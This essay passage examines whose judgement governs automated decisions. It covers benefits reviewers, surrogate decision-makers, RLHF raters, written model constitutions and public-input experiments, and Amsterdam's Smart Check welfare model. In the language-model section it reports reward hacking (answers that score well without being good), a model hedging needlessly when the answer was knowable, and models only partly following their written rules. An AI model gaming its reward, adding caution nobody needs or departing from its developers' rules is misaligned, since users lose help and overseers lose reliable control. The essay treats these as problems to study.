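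Edmund Burke took a similar position even about elected politicians. In 1774 he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld separates three things that people often conflate when they argue about Burke: whether a representative aims at the good of everyone or only of some, whose judgement she relies on, and how far she responds to the threat of punishment. An impartial reviewer should aim to be fair to everyone, use her own judgement within the rules and resist pressure from any side.

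Impartiality can also protect claimants from each other. Claimants with steady wages might support a tough rule for people with irregular wages, particularly if they thought the office would otherwise cut everyone's payments. If they were the majority, a representative who answered to claimants would have a reason to go along with them that an impartial reviewer would not have.

This defence seems right about the reviewer's duties in a single case. She should read the evidence, listen to the claimant, treat similar cases alike, ignore her own interests and give reasons. She can do all of this without having picked fruit herself. A deployer can therefore promise impartial review, which would be more honest than promising representation.

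The reviewer must also be reasonably impartial, and in this respect compares less well with a judge. A judge works for neither party and hears from both. The benefits reviewer works for the organisation that wants to refuse the claim, and sees the records that its designers chose to display. The recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought their job was to represent their employer's point of view. Some legal protections, such as the Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing reviewers for overriding decisions, bring the role closer to a judge's, but most reviewers lack them.

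Young has another objection to impartiality. Oxford University Press' *Key Thinker* profile of her says she criticised the philosopher Jürgen Habermas for a narrow idea of deliberation, which gave too little weight to emotion and to forms of communication such as storytelling. If the fruit picker telephones in tears and describes her October, a reviewer who set the story aside and looked at the payslips in the name of impartiality would be applying a poor version of it, since judges hear testimony too. Young's objection is a good reason to train reviewers to listen, but it doesn't show that they should take sides.

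The larger gap is in the rules the reviewer applies. A judge can leave the content of the law to others partly because the people subject to it can vote for the legislature that makes it. Parliament may well have set the income limit for the benefit, but managers chose the three-month average and the threshold of 80, and nobody represented the fruit picker when they did. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to a similar gap when it ruled that parliament should have defined the data used for profiling. Even a perfectly impartial reviewer who applied the average would refuse every seasonal worker.

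### What a careful reviewer cannot see

Even with unlimited time and complete independence, a reviewer learns about the system only from the cases it sends her. If the software underpays a claimant, his claim is among the 9,000 she never sees. Similarly, a recruiter who reviews a shortlist does not see the applicants the software left off it.

People who never apply are even harder to notice. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, recall that when the American health insurance website HealthCare.gov opened in 2013, many users struggled with its confusing navigation, unexplained insurance terms and the amount of information. If someone gives up on an application like this, there is no decision for a reviewer to override. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi calls physical absence from a representative process a "vacancy", and distinguishes it from silence, where people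 withhold what they might have said. A benefits office has both problems, because some people never apply and others apply but leave out circumstances the form doesn't ask about.

Some mistakes appear only when many cases are compared. Suppose seasonal workers submit 500 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims, and the software flags 150 of them, or 30%, but only about 9% of everyone else's. A reviewer who kept a tally would find that seasonal workers account for 15% of the flags on her desk. She could not tell whether that was high without knowing that they submit only 5% of all claims, and most of their claims never reach her. If ten reviewers shared the work, each would see about 15 seasonal workers a month and might not think of them as a group.

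An analyst with access to all the claims could find this pattern in an afternoon if the office recorded who was a seasonal worker. The analyst would find it harder to account for people who never applied, though a survey or population statistics might show how many there were. Neither kind of data would settle an objection to the system's purpose, such as the view that the office should assess hardship instead of income, or that it should not score people at all.

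Research on human oversight tends to pass over such objections. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that this research usually concentrates on whether the professional operating the system has sound judgement. Studies of recourse, meaning ways for affected people to reverse a decision, come closer to those people's concerns but usually begin after someone has chosen the target. By then, an institution may already have translated need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. Ji's argument is philosophical, mostly concerns choices that shape a whole life, and does not measure how often this happens. But in the benefits office, too, the fruit picker can ask how to bring her average under the limit only after managers have decided to use an average.

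Mihalcea and colleagues recommend starting earlier, with the problem itself, without assuming that AI is the solution. In child welfare, they would involve caseworkers, foster families and young people in foster care in the design. Caseworkers are the most likely of the three to review the system's output, and Mihalcea and colleagues evidently do not expect them to speak for the other two groups.

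### Asking reviewers instead of claimants

An office might still hope that reviewers, who deal with claimants every day, know roughly what claimants think. A simple hypothetical calculation shows how much it matters whether they do. The office plans to require three months of original payslips and wants to know how burdensome this would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Claimants would rate the burden at 7 on average, and reviewers at 5. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average, is 2 in both groups.

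The office doesn't know these averages and tries to estimate the first by asking a few people. If it does this many times, the average of its squared errors will be

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of people asked.

Bias is the difference between the average in the group the office draws on and the average among the people affected. For reviewers, the bias is 2. Variance is the standard deviation squared, which is 4. The formula assumes that the office chooses people at random from the group and that they answer independently.

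| Whom the office asks | Bias² | Variance ÷ number asked | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 25 reviewers | 4 | 0.16 | 4.16 |
| 25 randomly chosen affected people | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 25 affected people, with a one-point shift from self-selection | 1 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

Asking more reviewers averages out the noise in their individual opinions but leaves the two-point bias. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, the expected squared error would be 4, the same as asking one affected person chosen at random. Asking two such people would reduce it to 2, which is lower than any number of reviewers could achieve.

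If the office knew the size of the reviewers' bias, it could correct their answers by adding two points, but it would have to ask affected people to learn that size. It could also ask reviewers to predict claimants' ratings instead of giving their own, which could reduce the bias. If the bias disappeared, 25 reviewers would do as well as 25 randomly chosen affected people. The case against relying on reviewers therefore depends on their being systematically wrong, and an office should check whether they are before assuming so.

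Asking the people affected doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If only the angriest reply, and their ratings average 9, the sample will be as biased as the reviewers. A bias of one point is less serious, but it still makes the expected squared error about seven times that of a random sample. The sample can also be biased because the office's files leave people out. Suppose a fifth of the people affected have given up on applying and would rate the burden at 9. If the average for everyone affected is 7, those who did apply must average 6.5. A random sample from the files would then be half a point too low on average, which adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, more than chance adds with 25 people.

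An accurate average can also hide a minority's experience. Suppose 10% of the people affected have no fixed address and rate the burden at 10 because they have nowhere to keep documents. The overall average is still 7 if everyone else averages about 6.7. The office might conclude that the demand is a nuisance for everyone when it is close to impossible for some. A small sample may miss such a group altogether. A random sample of 25 has about a 7% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population, and about a 60% chance if the group makes up 2%.

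Estimating an average and learning what could go wrong are two jobs worth keeping separate. Mansbridge distinguishes "microcosmic" representation, in which an assembly is a representative sample of the population, from "selective" representation, in which an institution deliberately brings in groups that would otherwise be missing. A random sample is better for estimating an average. But if an office wants to learn what could go wrong, it should seek out people with no fixed address, for example, even though this makes the sample less typical. One of them may be able to explain a problem, though not how many people have it.

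The office also can't tell from an average of 7 whether to demand the documents. A burden of 7 may be worth it if payslips prevent a lot of fraud, and even a burden of 3 may be too much if they prevent none. The calculation scores each answer by how far it is from what affected people think, so it treats their opinion as the correct answer. That makes sense when the question is how burdensome they find something, but less sense for the decision itself, because taxpayers and future claimants also have a stake in it, and most affected people might be content with a rule that is unfair to a few.

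### How well people predict what others want

The two-point gap is invented, but medical researchers have measured how well people judge on behalf of others. When a patient cannot make decisions, doctors often ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this the substituted judgement standard. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers can't find out what patients want while they are incapacitated. Instead, they ask patients who can still answer what they would choose in hypothetical situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke and needing a machine to breathe. They separately ask each patient's relative to predict those choices.

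In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates, the people who decide for patients, predict what those patients would choose. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time. According to the summary in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve accuracy.

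Later research has produced similar averages. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 articles on people with dementia and the relatives or others who might decide for them, and found that these surrogates predicted patients' preferences with a median accuracy of 71%. Several studies reported better predictions after patients had discussed their values or preferences. However, one of the largest, with 2,750 pairs of patients and surrogates, found that discussion made surrogates less uncertain without reducing their errors. In another study, with just 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description.

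Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict, because a prediction is easy when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In a 2013 study of strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients said yes, so a stranger who answered yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across four scenarios.

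A Swiss survey shows the same thing even among couples. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 or over about their partners' wishes. 81% correctly predicted whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery. About 95% of the participants said they would refuse it themselves, so assuming that everybody would refuse should have been more accurate than asking people to predict their own partner's choice.

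The respondents did worse on matters where people differ more. About 42% were wrong even about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. Yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Confidence only weakly predicted accuracy. Those who felt they knew their partner's general wishes very well got about 0.7 more answers exactly right, out of 11, than those who felt they did not. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, in which case the true figures are worse.

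The direction of the errors matters for the sampling calculation, because asking more relatives would help if they were wrong at random. Several studies in the review by Clayton and colleagues found that relatives consistently underestimated how much particular values mattered to the patient. One study found this for 16 of 24 values, and another for not being a burden and for taking part in social activities. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely exclude their own. It suggests that some errors come from different attitudes to risk and not from misreading the partner. In either case, asking more relatives with the same tendency would not cancel the error out.

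Spouses misjudge patients' wishes about three times in ten, and some evidence suggests that a stranger with a file would be wrong more often. Meier and colleagues note that relatives, despite their mistakes, may still predict patients' wishes better than physicians do. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care patients said they wanted matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time, so a reviewer who relied on those records would often get patients' wishes wrong.

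However, these percentages don't apply to reviewers of automated decisions. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment to save or sustain life, and nobody has shown that people predict with the same accuracy how burdensome a demand for documents would be. Most reviewers also have a different task. A benefits reviewer who checks whether a payroll record belongs to the claimant does not need to know what he wants, so a 32% error rate in predicting preferences doesn't measure how often she will miss a record that belongs to someone else. The research is relevant to the narrower claim that she knows what claimants would say about a rule or a form.

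Relatives also have a claim to decide for a patient that does not depend on how accurately they predict the patient's wishes. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Of these, 21 supported the idea of software that would predict a patient's wishes, but a major theme was that surrogates, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Many patients might accept a worse prediction from a spouse because they want their spouse to decide. A reviewer has no such relationship with a claimant, so she cannot use one to justify her role when she predicts the claimant's wishes poorly.

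Finally, doctors ask relatives because the patient cannot answer. Most benefits claimants can answer for themselves, so an office that wants to know how they would manage without their payslips can telephone some of them.

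## Whose judgement corrects a language model?

Developers of language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people called raters to judge a model's outputs, and use those judgements to train it. While a benefits reviewer who overrides a refusal changes the result for one claimant, a rater who prefers one answer to another helps to change how the model responds to many strangers who later ask something similar, and she will probably never see those responses.

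The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue a text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) is now a historical account, but it shows clearly where human judgement enters the process.

### From a comparison to a trained model

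Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, the requests that people type into a model, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Each ranking contains between six and 36 comparisons between pairs of answers.

OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

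P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. It is 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. No person rated anything at this stage. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved too far from its earlier behaviour, because training on the score alone can produce answers that score well without being good.

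The reward model lets a few raters' judgements spread widely because it can score any number of answers in their place, including answers on subjects that none of them considered. When a user later asks the finished model a question, nobody needs to be in the loop. A rater's influence is closer to that of a person over the loop, who adjusts a system across many cases, except that somebody else tells the rater what to aim for.

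### Forty contractors and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. If they had shared the work equally, each would have ranked the model's answers to about 825 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so one person's choice usually served as the human preference.

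The contractors whose choices trained the model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time; guessing between two answers would have produced about 50% agreement. Another group of contractors, who contributed no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time. They call the contractors' rates quite high, although the group that trained the model disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

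To check how much the reward models depended on particular contractors, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. It therefore mattered little which of the contractors supplied the training data. But they all came from the same small pool, so the test is weak evidence about people outside it.

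OpenAI chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a practice task, and partly by how well they recognised sensitive content. The researchers also wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor comparing a useful but risky answer with a cautious one might have had to rank them one way in training and the other way in the evaluation, whatever her own opinion.

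Instructions to contractors can also have unintended effects. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that too many unpredictable factors were involved to know. Most of the contractors could presumably have predicted the result, but Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

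Developers have good reason to instruct raters closely. If 40 people each applied their own standard, the data would be noisy, and users have no reason to want one contractor's prejudices built into their answers. This resembles the argument for an impartial benefits reviewer and has the same limit, since a rater who faithfully applies the developer's standard isn't representing anyone else's.

Ouyang and colleagues are open about whose intentions they trained the model to follow. They name the contractors, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and themselves, because they wrote the instructions. They also name OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the data. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups is the right source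 of preferences, and they say that nobody can align a system with everyone's preferences at once. People who neither used nor rated the model had no direct part in the process, even if its answers affected them.

### What a majority label erases

When several raters judge the same answer, a developer can use the majority view as its label. Suppose ten raters judge 100 answers that a benefits chatbot might give about gaps in a claimant's employment. Two have done seasonal work and find all 100 answers insulting, while the other eight object to none. Every answer is labelled "acceptable", and the finished dataset doesn't record the two raters' objections. If the developer hired 1,000 raters in the same proportions, it would get the same labels by 800 votes to 200.

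The agreement rate would not reveal the problem. Ten raters form 45 pairs, of which 29 agree about each answer, or 64%. If the raters had no lasting differences but each carelessly objected to a random fifth of the answers, two raters would agree 68% of the time on average. The rates are close, and a majority vote would remove the objections in both cases. But it should remove only the careless ones, because the seasonal workers' objections show how some claimants will receive the answers. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to keep each person's ratings and check whether the same people object every time.

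When one rater judges each comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, no majority vote removes the minority's choices from the data, but training can still remove their influence on the model's answers. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. The reward model fits these choices best if A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39, so the gap between the scores still reflects how divided the raters were. But the language model then learns to produce whichever answer scores higher, and only the penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour limits this.

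Let β be the strength of that penalty, and suppose the model originally gave A and B equally often. At the point where the reward and the penalty balance, the odds of A against B are

e^(1.39 ÷ β) = 4^(1 ÷ β).

If β is 1, the model still gives answer B 20% of the time. If β is 0.1, it gives B about once in a million answers, so a four-to-one split among people almost disappears from the model's answers. The weaker training (β = 1) would not help the minority much either, because the model would give B to a random fifth of users rather than to those who prefer it.

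Ouyang and colleagues recognised the general problem. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to raters from that group. They also suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, but warn that these models could still affect everyone else. Neither remedy suits every disagreement. If two raters out of ten have misunderstood a tax rule, the developer should ignore them. Their mistake is like a case error, because it can be checked against an agreed standard, whereas the seasonal workers' objection is about what the standard should be.

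Some researchers have built datasets that preserve these differences. DICES, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google published in 2023, contains individual safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations by many raters in the United States and India, along with information such as each rater's gender and age group. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links survey answers from people in many countries to their ratings of conversations they held with different models. DICES is better for finding out whether people disagree about the same text. PRISM's participants largely chose their own topics, so their ratings may differ because their conversations did, but the dataset also shows what different people want to use a model for.

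### Written rules and AI feedback

Developers now also write down how they want a model to behave and use AI to apply the text. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the text is a list of principles called a constitution. A model compares two answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle, such as being respectful. The developer can train a reward model on these choices as it would on a person's. In the version used in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), human comparisons still taught the model to be helpful, while the constitution governed how it avoided harm. People still set the standard for harmlessness, but they do so by writing principles that the model then interprets.

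OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes and that dozens have written parts of the text. A group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Changes come from outside comments as well as from problems that staff find, new policies and new products.

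The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users and the businesses that build on the model can override the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. If a user asks the model to insult him for fun, it should generally do so despite a lower-ranking rule against abuse. Users with minority tastes can therefore ask for a style or point of view that majority labelling would have excluded, but this does not help people affected by somebody else's conversation with the model.

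OpenAI uses several techniques to teach this behaviour, including deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. OpenAI leaves the exact training recipe out of the Model Spec because the recipe may change even when the intended behaviour stays the same. Outsiders can therefore read and criticise the rules, but they cannot tell from them how much the choices of paid raters still count, or what happens when those choices conflict with the AI's feedback.

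Language models do not always follow the rules written for them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, sometimes because training accidentally taught them something that conflicts with it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. These percentages are out of date, because the developers have since replaced both models and OpenAI reports broad improvements in its own tests.

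### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

If a text has this much influence, a developer could ask the public to help write it. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region.

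The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced repetition and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each.

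The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant, which left 275. They treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing the constitution would not give the model any means of reporting a crime. The decision is understandable, but it means a participant's view of what the system should do could be excluded because it did not fit the training method.

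Huang and colleagues chose among the remaining statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants by how they voted and found two groups. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included.

| Share of group A that agrees | Share of group B that agrees | Score | Result |
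|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.77 | Included |
| 95% | 50% | 0.48 | Excluded |
| 40% | 95% | 0.38 | Excluded |

Group A could not impose the second statement even if it were nine times as large as group B, so the measure protects a minority better than a majority vote does. But group B cannot get the third statement adopted either, however much its members need it. The measure favours rules that few people object to, and these may not include the rules that matter most to a small group. It also protects only groups that show up in the voting pattern. If seasonal workers were split between the two groups, their shared objection would have no special protection.

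The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

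Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model and Anthropic's scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which may reflect the public constitution's emphasis on access.

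Paid American raters also compared the models in conversation. Their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in how harmful the answers were. The paper labels the second score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model's answers were less harmful.

A political test compared the models' answers with opinion surveys of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Surprisingly, the public version matched every group slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this was because the public version declined to give an opinion more often. That is not necessarily a failure, since the participants had asked for an impartial model, not one that shared their politics. On questions that evidence can settle, the public version sometimes gave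 fuller answers. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The experiment is good evidence that a developer can turn public input into a working model without obvious damage to its abilities. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct test of whether it followed the principles. The participants also did not decide which principle should take priority when two conflict, so that is left to the model. People who all agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind may disagree strongly about which matters more.

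### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI reported in early 2025, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August it published a fuller exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

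The participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and gave their reasons. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers using the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

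The 80% figure does not mean that four-fifths of people endorsed the rules. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. It also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec. Because the figure is an average, it does not show whether the same participants disagreed each time, as the two seasonal workers did. OpenAI leaves disagreement among the participants to future research.

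OpenAI tried using both a researcher, who read the responses as a whole, and an automated process to turn the disagreements into proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey could not measure. OpenAI did not check the final wording with the participants.

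OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not.

| What participants favoured | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate | Adopted as a clarification |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
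| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards |

The adopted change appears in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Under this rule, the model may write a speech in favour of a named candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

OpenAI announced that same month that it would allow erotica for adults. Many of the survey's participants had supported the idea. The announcement still drew heavy criticism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). A developer that wants to follow public opinion can therefore find that some people support a change and others are angry about it.

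OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the request for tailored political content. Participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time, and may not have considered what would happen if campaigns sent millions of such messages. Most of the harm would fall on the people who received the messages, who had not asked for them. The company may have protected affected people better by refusing than by following the survey, but it also decided which of the public's preferences to act on. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) observes that the final authority remained with the provider, not the people surveyed.

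In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public input. It updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. The changes included clearer principles for conversations with teenagers and a new section on being clear about a model's capabilities and limits. OpenAI does not attribute any of these changes to a public survey in its announcement in *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### Which public?

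Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's survey each reached many more people than the 40 contractors of 2022, but a broader sample may still not represent the people affected. Asking more people from the wrong group does not help, as with the reviewers who underestimated the burden of finding payslips.

Anthropic's sample excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. Huang and colleagues added this screen because an earlier trial without it had produced poor data. They assumed it would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans in a 2023 survey had heard of or used ChatGPT. But that figure also suggests the screen could have removed a large minority of adults. The researchers also could not balance the sample by race using the survey company's tools. All the participants were American, although people elsewhere use the models too,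 and the researchers accept that other communities might produce different principles.

People who know little about AI can still be affected by it. Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to summarise claims for its reviewers, and the summary of the fruit picker's claim leaves out that her season ended in September. She may lose money because of a model she has never used or heard of. Anthropic's screen might have excluded her, and OpenAI's survey would have excluded her if she could not read English. If she had taken part, she would probably have ranked answers to questions about politics or sex, not summaries of benefit claims.

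Even a perfectly random sample would not solve this, because an objection shared by a group as small as seasonal workers would barely change the average. Mihalcea and colleagues recommend that people from the communities most likely to be affected help set guidelines for assessing AI. They also warn that the wish to build systems on a large scale may conflict with designing them around particular communities.

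This conflict is especially sharp for a general-purpose model. Its developer cannot list everyone it will affect, because other organisations will use it in ways the developer has not thought of. A survey of the general public is a reasonable way to choose defaults such as how the model discusses elections, where nearly everyone has a stake, but a poor way to find out what a summary of a benefit claim must not leave out. The benefits office knows which claims the model summarises and who made them, so it is much better placed than the developer to ask them.

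## What happens when affected people are consulted?

If the benefits office consults claimants about its three-month average, it has to choose whom to ask, how much to explain first and what to do with the answers. The main methods of consultation differ on all three.

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn about the system | What power they usually have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Whoever replies, or a sample that the office draws | A few lines of explanation | None beyond their answers |
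| Interviews | People whom the office or a researcher picks | Whatever the interviewer explains, and they can ask for more | None, but they can raise subjects nobody asked about |
| Standing client council | Claimants and organisations that speak for them, often for years | Briefings and documents that build up over time | Formal advice, which the office may have to consider |
| Randomly selected panel | People drawn by lot, usually balanced by age, sex and so on | Evidence from experts over several days | Joint recommendations |
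| Joint design | A small group working with the developers | Drafts, data and test results | A share in choosing the rules, as far as the office allows |

Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* describes an online survey from May 2023 on whether and how residents wanted to be involved in the city's use of algorithms. Amsterdam also held ten "design dialogues" with residents and others for its general vision on AI, according to Open Research Amsterdam. The European Commission's citizen panels work in groups of about 12 and then in full sessions before they make recommendations.

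A survey can reach thousands of people, but a fruit picker who answers it in July, while earning a full wage, may well rate a three-month average of income as fair. An interviewer who went through her year with her month by month would probably find the problem in October, when the average still includes her summer wages. After three years of briefings, a member of a client council can argue with a statistician, but she has also become less like other claimants.

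### Being heard and having a say

The same method can give people more or less influence. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public involvement in its urban programmes, ranked levels of influence on an eight-rung ladder in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or cure them of their complaints. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear and be heard, but officials keep the right to decide. People have a say that officials cannot simply set aside only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

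If the benefits office invites comments on its average but only files them, it is on the fourth rung, consultation. If it gives claimants two of the ten seats on an advisory board, it has reached placation. It would reach partnership if it needed a claimants' union to agree before it changed the average, roughly as a German employer needs the works council's consent. A survey would rank higher than a client council if the office were bound by the survey's result but left the council's letters unanswered.

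Arnstein's ladder measures only how much power participants have. A claimants' union might have full control of the rule and still overlook seasonal workers, so a higher rung is not always better for a seasonal fruit picker. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to automate part of its welfare checks shows what a client council can and can't achieve. The city began designing the software, Smart Check, in 2019. MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained several versions of the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project.

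Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted software to do the first screening, to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection.

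Amsterdam's officials knew the risks because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm's risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city therefore chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about an applicant, which lets staff see what raised a score. The final version used 15 facts, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes because they can reveal ethnic background. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

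Smart Check also had more human review than most systems. In the system's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city promised that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide. It also promised training and written instructions against automation bias.

In the autumn of 2021, staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The council heard about the model's purpose, data and bias analysis, asked the team questions and met with them twice more. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam gives three reasons for this advice. The model at that point used year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. The council also thought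 the use of personal data was disproportionate, and it objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control over the city's algorithms.

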